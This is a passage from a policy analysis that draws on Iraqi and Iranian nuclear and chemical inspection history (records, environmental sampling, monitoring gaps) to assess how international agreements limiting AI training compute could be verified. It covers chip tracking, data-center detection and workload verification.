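The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. Kay led the group first, followed by Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM. They found remnants of old programs but no active ones. Duelfer's 2004 report concluded that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" (quoted in Emptywheel, *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness, Saddam Hussein*, 2009). The Congressional Research Service (2004) summarizes the report as finding that American assessments of Iraq's weapons had been mostly wrong.

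Duelfer found that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programs. According to RFE/RL, Saddam also deliberately left the programs' status unclear, mainly to deter Iran. He therefore needed the Security Council to believe the weapons were gone while Iran suspected he still had them. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether their country had such weapons. Duelfer's conclusion that Saddam intended to restart the programs is less certain, because investigators found no written plan.

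Even a more open Iraq would have had trouble proving its case. In a January 1999 report, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, UNSCOM refused to accept Iraq's claims without further verification and asked for records of production and destruction, and of the decisions behind them. UNMOVIC took its list of open questions partly from that report. Many concerned the difference between what Iraq had once had and what it could prove it had destroyed, and governments that already distrusted Iraq assumed the difference was hidden weapons.

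They gave these gaps too much weight. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq still has weapons. Gaps in the records would be certain if Iraq had kept weapons, and 90% likely if it had destroyed them all in secret. Finding gaps should then raise the verifier's estimate only to 53%. Iraq's earlier lies were a better reason for suspicion, but they were evidence about its honesty, not about what it still had in 2003.

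### Erasing records and moving chips

A data center's operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete its records in minutes. The finished model may fit on a drive that an employee can carry in a pocket. A day's notice would therefore ruin an inspection meant to find out what the chips had been doing, and even a surprise visit could come too late if guards delayed the inspectors at the gate. Verifiers need instruments that are already running, like UNSCOM's cameras, and copies of the data stored where the operator can't delete them.

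Large numbers of chips are much harder to remove. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. The table assumes that 20 crews each take half an hour to disconnect a server and load it onto a truck.

| H100s at the site | Servers | Weight | Time to remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1.3 tonnes | Half an hour |
| 1,000 | 125 | 16 tonnes | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 160 tonnes | About 31 hours |
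| 100,000 | 12,500 | 1,600 tonnes | About 13 days |

At that rate, a site's operator could remove 1,000 chips during a 17-hour delay like those of 1996, but only about half of 10,000. A three-week delay, like the one at the Ministry of Agriculture, would be long enough to empty any site in the table. Inspectors should therefore have the right to stop vehicles leaving, and the agreement should treat a refusal lasting more than a few hours as a violation. Even with the chips gone, a large site would still have its power supply and cooling, as the substation at Tarmiya remained after Iraq removed the calutrons.

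If possessing unregistered chips were itself a violation, deleting records would do little to help the operator of an undeclared site. It would help more at a declared site, where the chips are legal but a particular training run may not be. But verifiers can install instruments at declared sites in advance.

### Clearing a state that destroyed its chips

Suppose a government says that it shredded 20,000 H100s with no inspectors present. Several kinds of evidence could support it:

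- **Scrap.** The servers would leave about 325 tonnes of it, and a laboratory could check samples for fragments of the right chips. Iraq's planted missile parts show why scrap is not enough by itself.
- **Paperwork from the time.** This would include the order to destroy the chips, the scrap company's invoices and the owner's accounts. It is more convincing if independent firms hold copies.
- **Electricity records.** The chips would have used about 20 megawatts, so demand at the site should have dropped when they were switched off.
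- **Witnesses.** Inspectors could interview the workers separately and compare their accounts.

The four tests could not rule out that the government had hidden the real chips and shredded something else. But suppose a false claim would pass each test half the time and a true one 90% of the time, and that the results are independent. If the government's claim passed all four, a verifier who initially saw a 50% chance that it was false should lower that to about 9%.

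The agreement should state in advance how much evidence is enough to close a file. Iraq repeatedly asked inspectors to declare its files closed, and an innocent government has less reason to cooperate if it can't tell when that will happen. A government may also want its rivals to overestimate its compute, much as Saddam wanted Iran to fear weapons he no longer had. Requiring owners to keep retired chips so that inspectors can count them would prevent most disputes over how many chips remain.

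The lesson from Iraq applies partly to compute. Delaying inspectors would help a cheating government less than it helped Iraq, because thousands of chips take longer to remove than a room full of documents. But an operator can delete the records of a training run faster than Iraq could burn its files, so surprise visits will not be enough unless instruments are already in place. The problem of unwitnessed destruction applies fully, because inspectors cannot tell from sales records whether the owner of a missing chip shredded it or hid it.

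## Keeping track when access is cut, as in Iran

Iraqi guards delayed UN inspectors for hours or weeks, but Iran kept IAEA inspectors away from parts of its nuclear program for years. Since the strikes of June 2025, it has kept them away from most of the program. Inspectors have recovered a surprising amount of evidence after long absences, but some gaps in their record of Iran's program are now permanent.

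### Natanz, Arak and a refitted workshop

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the government, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The group had the locations right but thought Natanz was a fuel factory. Outside analysts concluded from satellite photographs that it was for enriching uranium. In February 2003 IAEA inspectors found a pilot plant there and underground halls meant for about 50,000 centrifuges. The Arak plant was meant to make heavy water for a reactor that could also have produced plutonium.

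Iran said its program was peaceful and that it had not yet been obliged to report the plants. It had a point about the timing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) explains that the original rule required design information only about 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build it.

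Iran broke its safeguards agreement at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that was supposedly a watch factory. Iran said it had only made centrifuge parts there, and refused to let inspectors take environmental samples until August 2003. By then it had refitted much of the building, but the samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas, which it had previously said was lost through leaking valves. It blamed the highly enriched particles on used parts from the Khan network, and by 2005 the IAEA's own measurements largely supported this.

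Iran removed far more at Lavizan-Shian, a military research site in Tehran that the exile group had also made accusations about. Satellite photographs show buildings there in August 2003 and scraped earth the following spring. Iran said the site had studied defenses against nuclear attack and that the military had given the land back to the city. Inspectors found no nuclear material in the soil in 2004, but the IAEA warned that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect. The IAEA later concluded from other information that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at the site in 2003.

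### Fordow and the stolen archive

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that they had known about it for some time. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran called the plant a backup in case someone bombed Natanz, and said it had returned to the 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA replied that a state cannot change that rule on its own.

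In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated bomb-related work until the end of 2003 and had continued some of it until 2009. It found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work, and its Board closed the file that December. Iran still cites the Board's decision. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, called the decision's omission from an American-backed draft resolution "selective amnesia".

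In January 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of documents and disks from a warehouse in Tehran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it that April as proof of a secret weapons program, and Iran called it a forgery. In September he named a second warehouse, at Turquzabad, and alleged that Iran had recently removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material from it.

The IAEA checked the Israeli information for itself. In February 2019 inspectors sampled Turquzabad, which Iran had emptied the year before, and found particles of processed uranium. In early 2020 they asked to visit two other places, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for months, but inspectors got in that summer and found uranium particles at both.

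The IAEA stopped asking about Marivan in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the other three places (Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad) were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran denies this and has suggested that saboteurs could have left the particles.

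This finding is narrower than Netanyahu's claims. It concerns a program that ended more than 20 years ago, and the IAEA has not confirmed the figure of 15 kilograms. But the agency also doesn't know what happened to the nuclear material or contaminated equipment. A June 2025 Board resolution, quoted in FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), accused Iran of "sanitizing locations" and failing to say where these things are now. (FDD is a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran.)

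### Monitoring under the 2015 deal

The 2015 nuclear deal limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, how far, and with how many centrifuges. A secret enrichment plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, so the deal let inspectors track both from an early stage. They monitored uranium from ore concentrate onward. Cameras and seals covered the machines that made rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts to produce, so inspectors could see how many Iran made and where they went. Instruments at Natanz measured the enrichment level continuously, and inspectors could visit the enrichment plants every day. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of all this at €10.4 million a year.

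If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site and Iran would not let inspectors in, the deal set a timetable:

1. Iran and the agency had 14 days from the request for access to settle the matter.
2. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision by themselves.
3. Iran then had three days to comply.

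Critics said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. Supporters answered that uranium is very hard to remove completely, and the samples from Kalaye and Turquzabad support this. Nobody is known to have used the procedure, so it is unclear whether Iran would have obeyed a decision made under it.

From January 2016 the IAEA regularly verified that Iran was keeping its commitments. It reported even small excesses, such as when Iran twice went slightly over its 130-tonne limit on heavy water in 2016. Iran began breaking the main limits in 2019, but it announced this, so its breaches barely tested whether the monitoring could catch a secret one. Turquzabad was a better test. The IAEA believes that Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment there until 2018, more than two years into the deal, and Israel found the site rather than the IAEA.

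### How the IAEA lost the record

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one, and on February 23, 2021 it stopped carrying out the rest, including the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's extra cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, but Iran never handed over the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal.

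Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, so they continued to measure the uranium there. But they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

| | Last verified | Can the IAEA restore the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 | No, according to the IAEA |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 | No, according to the IAEA |
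| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | No, according to the IAEA |
| Enriched uranium stocks | May 17, 2025 | Perhaps, if Iran presents the material |
| Fordow enrichment plant | June 10, 2025 | Depends on access and on what survived the bombing |

On June 12, 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any transfers. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger.

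The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing started. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60% and would need little further enrichment to reach the 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from the plants' past output. At 60%, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

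### The position in late 2026

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. In November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In June, after an American-Iranian memorandum on ending the war, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But fighting resumed within weeks. Since the February attacks, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September.

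That month the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, 15 months after finding it in noncompliance. The Board had put off this step at five meetings to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) says new UN penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

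Inspectors should normally check material like the 60% uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but they have not seen it for almost 18 months. Nobody outside Iran is known to have established whether it survived the bombing. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Iran could have been moving the uranium, repairing the tunnels or doing something else, and the agency couldn't tell which without going inside.

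The fourth enrichment plant is still on Iran's list of declared facilities, but the IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel complex, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has said only that the plant was "subjected to" attack.

Najafi argues that the war caused the break in the record and has made inspections impossible, and that international law excuses a country from an obligation in those circumstances. He points out that the IAEA itself stopped work for safety reasons, and says it has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. On November 29 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks. Iran also says that inspections during the war would help its enemies choose targets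 (Rahman, 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*).

The four Western powers reply that nothing technical prevents a visit and that the inspectors have long been ready to return, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran is right that the strikes interrupted inspections that were still taking place in June 2025. But it had removed the cameras three years earlier, and the danger at bombed enrichment plants doesn't explain why it never told the agency what happened to the uranium.

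### Why later visits cannot fill every gap

Continuity of knowledge is inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where controlled items are, kept by seals, cameras and visits. With this record, they don't have to establish everything again at each visit. If they seal a full storage room and find the seal intact six months later, they can rely on their old measurements. Otherwise, they have to measure the contents again, and even that may not be enough to restore the record.

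How much inspectors can recover after a gap in access depends on whether they know what should be there. The current stock of any item is the earlier stock, plus what the state has made or received since, minus what it has used, lost or sent elsewhere. If the state may have hidden part of what it made during the gap, inspectors can't work out the total by counting what it shows them today.

In June 2025 Iran's three older enrichment plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. Even if inspectors returned and counted every one, they would not know how many others Iran's workshops had made since February 2021, so a hidden plant could contain a few hundred or several thousand. This is why the IAEA says it cannot restore its record of centrifuge production.

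The enriched uranium would be easier to account for, because inspectors know roughly how much there was. If Iran presented all 440.9 kilograms of the 60% material and the measurements matched, that part of the gap would mostly close. But the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. If inspectors could find only 400 kilograms, the missing 41 would contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly one significant quantity. Even if Iran were honest, it might be unable to show whether that uranium was under the rubble, and inspectors could not assume that it was.

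### A data center after six months without monitoring

Suppose a government declares a data center with 10,000 H100s, then expels the inspectors for six months. When the inspectors return, they have to find out which chips were moved and what the chips computed.

Inspectors can check the chips more reliably than they could check uranium, because each chip has its own serial number and often a cryptographic key, while a cylinder of uranium gas can be swapped for another with the same contents. Suppose that of 10,000 original chips, 9,700 respond correctly, the owner produces 200 broken ones, and 100 are missing. The missing chips are only 1% of the total, but they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed threshold, in under ten months. The inspectors would put the missing chips' serial numbers on a watch list and ask for scrap or sales records.

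The chips that are present might have spent most of the six months somewhere else. The owner could also have brought in undeclared chips and removed them before the inspectors arrived. Numbered seals on the declared racks would work without electricity or a network connection, and if every seal is intact, the chips in those racks probably stayed where they were. The seals would not reveal undeclared chips, but the building's power supply would limit how many the owner could have run there.

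Inspectors would find it harder to reconstruct what the chips computed. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. That is enough for six training runs at a threshold of 10^25, but only 6% of a run at 10^27, the loosest proposed threshold. Under that threshold, inspectors could be confident that these chips had not broken the limit on their own, even without knowing what they computed. They would still have to make sure that the results had not become part of a longer run.

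Under a stricter threshold, they would need other evidence. A grid company's meter could help if the site had no other source of electricity. If the site had used only a tenth of its normal power, the chips could have done at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Normal power use, however, would not show whether the chips had been serving customers or training a forbidden model.

The owner could also hand over logs, saved copies of models and the data used, and let verifiers rerun a sample. Suppose this convincingly accounted for 95% of what the chips could have done. The other 5% would be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for a violation that needs 10^25 FLOP but enough for three that need 10^24 each. But the owner wrote the logs, so verifiers may be unable to tell whether the chips were idle during a gap or the owner deleted the records.

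Even if the inspectors proved a violation, the owner would already have the model and could have copied it anywhere. Iran, by contrast, would still have to do more work to turn its 60% uranium into a bomb.

### What a compute agreement could do better

If inspectors lost access to a country that imports all its chips, they could still check its chip total against foreign makers' sales records, though smuggling would make this check less reliable. Inspectors had no comparable check when Iran barred them from the workshops where it made its own centrifuges. They would also have none for chips made in China if China barred them from its factories.

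Copies of monitoring data should go abroad immediately so that the host can't withhold them, as Iran did. Inspectors also need to make a first visit soon after each declaration, because they can't restore a record that was never started, which is the problem with Iran's fourth enrichment plant.

The 24-day timetable for access would be far too slow for chips. Iraq once imposed a three-week delay, and even that would be long enough to empty a very large data center.

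An agreement could also require chips to stop when inspectors leave, so that no computing goes unrecorded. In wartime, though, an enemy could shut down a country's data centers by making them too dangerous to inspect. Governments that depend on AI for defense would probably refuse such a rule, but they might accept it for the largest training clusters if they could keep other chips running.

The lesson from Iran applies partly to compute. Inspectors who return after a gap can identify each chip and compare the total with foreign sales records, so they could often correct their count better than the IAEA can correct its count of Iran's centrifuges. But they usually couldn't reconstruct everything the chips had computed, and under the stricter thresholds, a few weeks without access to a large data center could be long enough for a violation.

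## Proving a violation without radioactive or chemical traces

Iran refitted the Kalaye workshop before letting inspectors in, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium there. Nuclear and chemical weapons work produces unusual atoms and molecules, and some of them escape and stay recognizable for years. Inspectors who arrive late at a data center can't expect to find similar traces, because training a forbidden model leaves the chips physically much as they were.

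### Uranium dust

Environmental sampling works because every nuclear process releases a little material, however well sealed the plant is, as the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* explains. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths 10 centimeters square and send them to an IAEA laboratory in Austria. According to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, the agency can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material (a trillionth of a gram of uranium contains about 2.5 billion atoms).

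Laboratories analyze the cloths in two ways. Bulk analysis measures all the material on a cloth together, which is more sensitive but gives only an average. Particle analysis measures single grains. If a cloth held 99 grains of natural uranium and one equal-sized grain of 90% enriched uranium, the average would be only 1.6% uranium-235, which could come from an ordinary civilian plant. Particle analysis could pick out the weapon-grade grain.

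Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the dust does not decay in any period that matters to inspectors. Cleaning rarely removes all of it. The IAEA reports that Stephan Vogt, who headed the laboratory, compared a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains after cleaning. The agency began taking swipes in Iraq in the 1990s, at a bombed site where inspectors could not collect their usual samples.

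### Krypton from reprocessing

Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Operators have to cut the fuel open, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, considers it the best airborne tracer because it is hard to capture, does not react with anything and is not washed out of the air by rain. British and American aircraft were already collecting it in the 1950s to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making.

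Schoeppner assumes that separating one significant quantity of plutonium releases at least 128 trillion becquerels of krypton-85 (a becquerel is one decay per second). *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* recommends a detection limit of 0.14 becquerels per cubic meter of air. If the krypton spread evenly through a layer of air 1 kilometer deep, it would reach that limit over about 900,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of France and Germany combined. A real plume is patchier, and a plant may release the gas over months.

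The main difficulty is the krypton already in the air. According to Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015), decades of reprocessing have left about 1.5 becquerels per cubic meter in the Northern Hemisphere, more than ten times the detection limit. Schoeppner estimates that monitoring a country the size of China with 90% certainty would take about 50 air samples a day from random places. Detecting a plant that separates only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year would take about 150.

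A small reprocessing plant could fit inside a converted factory and look like any other factory in satellite images, but it would still release detectable krypton. A small data center is just as hard to recognize from above and releases no comparable trace.

### Nerve agents in soil

On August 25, 1988, witnesses saw Iraqi aircraft bomb the Kurdish village of Birjinni. Iraq had denied carrying out chemical attacks, but almost four years after the bombing, a forensic team took soil and metal from four of the bomb craters. The British defense laboratory at Porton Down found traces of mustard gas in two craters and of the nerve agent sarin in the other two, according to Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993).

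The laboratory found sarin's breakdown products, not sarin itself. Water strips the fluorine from sarin and leaves isopropyl methylphosphonic acid, which slowly turns into methylphosphonic acid. Several nerve agents break down into methylphosphonic acid, but isopropyl methylphosphonic acid identifies sarin. PRIF's *Fact Sheet Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026) describes other evidence, including a by-product of making sarin and the bonds sarin forms with blood proteins.

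Chemical traces are much less dependable than uranium dust. *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* reports that Porton Down found no chemical agents or breakdown products in soil from Halabja, which Iraq had also attacked with gas, or from two other attack sites. Ala'Aldeen (2005) concludes in *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents* that natural processes remove the chemicals from soil unless something hard or sheltered protects them. A clean soil sample taken years later is therefore weak evidence that there was no attack.

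### Shock waves from nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends out seismic waves that distant instruments can record. The international test-ban organization (CTBTO) has 307 certified monitoring facilities, out of a planned 337. Its head says the network can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, or about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The network detected all six declared North Korean tests.

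Instruments close to a test site can detect much smaller explosions. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) estimates that seismologists can detect events of magnitude 2 to 2.5 at Russia's Arctic test site with 90% confidence. For small explosions there, the report uses the formula m = 4.3 + log₁₀ Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons, so magnitude 2 corresponds to about 5 tons and magnitude 2.5 to about 15 tons. If a large underground cavity muffled the explosion, the detection limit would rise to between 100 and 600 tons.

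Seismic waves from a nuclear test pass within minutes, but instruments in many countries record them, and the testing state cannot delete those recordings. In 1997 American media reported a possible Russian test in the Arctic, and seismologists used such recordings to show that it was a small earthquake. Radioactive xenon can help confirm that an explosion was nuclear, but xenon-133 has a half-life of only 5.2 days, so less than 2% of it is left after a month.

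Even so, some cases remain unresolved. In the statement, Floyd was responding to reports of possible tests in the hundreds of tonnes. The network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date in question, June 22, 2020, but a test of a few hundred tonnes could have been too small for it to detect.

### What a training run gives off

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. An infrared camera might detect some of it, but the heat would be the same whether the chips were doing prohibited work, serving customers or forecasting the weather.

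Electricity records can show a data center's large load, which stays nearly constant day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A data center with its own generators might not appear in a power company's records.

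Fans and compressors make noise and vibrations that could help confirm a suspicion about an underground site. But sensors have to be near the site to detect them, so they are little use for searching a country. Network traffic is most revealing inside the cluster, where the chips exchange updates to the model. Outside the cluster, a verifier would see only occasional downloads and uploads, like those of many other businesses.

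None of these signals proves that the chips are training a model. Training a model and running a finished one both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and they use the same circuits.

A training run leaves little physical evidence. The chips' working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and an operator can overwrite the drives that hold the logs and the model. Heavy use may wear a chip slightly, but the wear would not show what the chip had computed. Inspectors could not date a training run from a wiped chip the way they could work out in which years North Korea had separated plutonium at Yongbyon.

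### How small a data center satellites can find

Even without radioactive or chemical traces, verifiers can look for the data center itself. Joshua Clymer's 2025 data center classifier, the source of Koopmanschap and Barten's detection figures, found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

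Four is a very small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total sample size or say how many large facilities it included, so it is hard to know how strong the evidence from the perfect score is. If there were ten, a classifier that finds only three-quarters of large sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all. They don't give a false-alarm rate either. In a country with a million commercial buildings, a rate of one in a thousand would mean inspectors had to check about 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings.

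The change at around 10 megawatts makes physical sense, because smaller data centers use more ordinary cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the building needs only about 2,000 square meters, and just 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
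| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

These figures are for a data center that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule it out.

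Recognizing a data center in a photograph is also easier than finding one in a whole country. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts, ten times Clymer's cutoff, could together hold a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on permits and company statements as well as satellite images, but a secret government site might have no public paperwork. Even after fully analyzing a site, Epoch AI may not know who uses the chips or how much they use them.

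### Chips, staff and the model as evidence

Some researchers think verifiers can do without chemical traces, because a forbidden training run needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and people to run them. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers an operation spread over several sites and argues that a combination of methods would very likely expose it. MIRI advocates an international agreement for such a pause.

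Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to find secret data centers. This seems right. Under a registration rule, unregistered chips would themselves prove a violation, whatever they had computed. Human sources may also lead inspectors to them. But this kind of evidence can't prove a violation at a declared site, where the chips and staff are legal.

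The trained model is also evidence if inspectors can obtain it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^24 FLOP with about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^25 with about 17 trillion. The finished file would be about 200 gigabytes in both cases, so inspectors could not tell from its size which threshold the developer had crossed.

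Inspectors could test how capable the model is. An unusually capable model would be suspicious, but its developer might have used better algorithms rather than more compute, or its owner might have stolen it or copied it from another country. A stronger test is to ask the owner for the model's training history and check whether registered chips could have produced it. Failure to provide a credible history could itself be a violation. But a government might use a secret model only inside its intelligence agencies, where inspectors would never see it.

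### Checking what known chips are doing

Since so little evidence remains after a run, verifiers have to collect it during the run. Researchers are working on several ways to do this at declared data centers.

**Measuring electricity.** During training, many chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so their power use can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how a verifier might detect this rhythm in a facility's total power use. In one illustration, power use rises and falls 0.9 times a second during training and has no regular rhythm when the chips are serving customers. But the equipment that delivers power to the chips can suppress a narrow band of frequencies, and if the training rhythm falls in that band, the verifier's meter won't show it.

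Sensors next to the chip avoid part of this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current going into a single Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings cover training, serving customers and work unrelated to AI, and some contain training hidden in work declared as serving. A large data center has tens of thousands of chips, so verifiers would need to take these measurements on a far larger scale.

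**Rerunning declared work.** Verifiers can rerun a random sample of an operator's declared jobs and check whether the results match. Deciding what counts as a match is hard because computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1,001. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that gives 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a long training run, these differences can add up to a noticeably different model.

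*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that verifiers can use these rounding errors as evidence of which hardware and software an operator ran. With enough information about the original setup, software can reproduce a language model's calculations exactly, including the errors, even on a different Nvidia chip. The errors are perhaps the closest thing in computing to an isotope ratio, but they exist only in results that somebody has kept. The paper's result covers running finished models, not training them.

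Rerunning declared jobs cannot reveal a job the operator left out, so verifiers also have to check that the declared work accounts for the chips' full computing capacity. At a large site, even a few percent of unexplained capacity could be enough for a violation under the stricter thresholds.

Network taps, devices on the cables between chips, could record the data the chips exchange, and verifiers could compare it with the declared work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues think taps could be added to existing clusters, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Both sides would have to trust that the taps don't leak the operator's secrets.

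None of this is ready for a treaty between rival governments. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and that computing work would probably be difficult to identify from power use alone if a government was trying to cheat. They thought inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to meet each challenge they identified, but many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's more optimistic *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), verification in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One version would need special hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides trust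 to analyze confidential data.

The 2026 results are progress, but a test on one chip falls far short of showing that a method would work in a live data center whose operator is trying to deceive the verifier. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a May meeting on these and related methods drew just over 100 researchers and engineers.

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they could not reveal an unknown data center, because somebody has to install the sensors and taps, and the operator has to hand over the jobs to rerun. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task.

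Environmental sampling lets inspectors find and identify particles from uranium enrichment years later, but a training run leaves almost nothing in the chips once the operator has wiped them. Compute verifiers therefore have to record evidence while the chips are running, or find unregistered chips.

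## Estimating how long hidden chips stay useful

A training run leaves so little evidence that a hidden cluster could go unnoticed for years. How much that matters depends partly on how long the chips stay useful. AI chips are reputed to age quickly. If they do, a country that hid some when an agreement began would soon gain little from them, and verifiers could worry less about the ones they missed. Hidden plutonium doesn't lose its usefulness quickly, though some other hidden weapons do.

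### Plutonium, tritium and Iraq's old shells

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a bomb's core loses only about 0.14% of it in 50 years. The plutonium's radiation also slowly damages the metal, but JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium in most American weapon types would last at least 100 years. A verifier who can't find 8 kilograms of plutonium therefore has to treat it as a possible bomb for as long as any agreement is likely to last.

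Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, raises the yield of many modern nuclear weapons. Its half-life is 12.3 years, so a supply shrinks by about 5.5% a year and countries have to replace the tritium in their weapons regularly. A country that hid such weapons would need a source of tritium to keep them at full yield.

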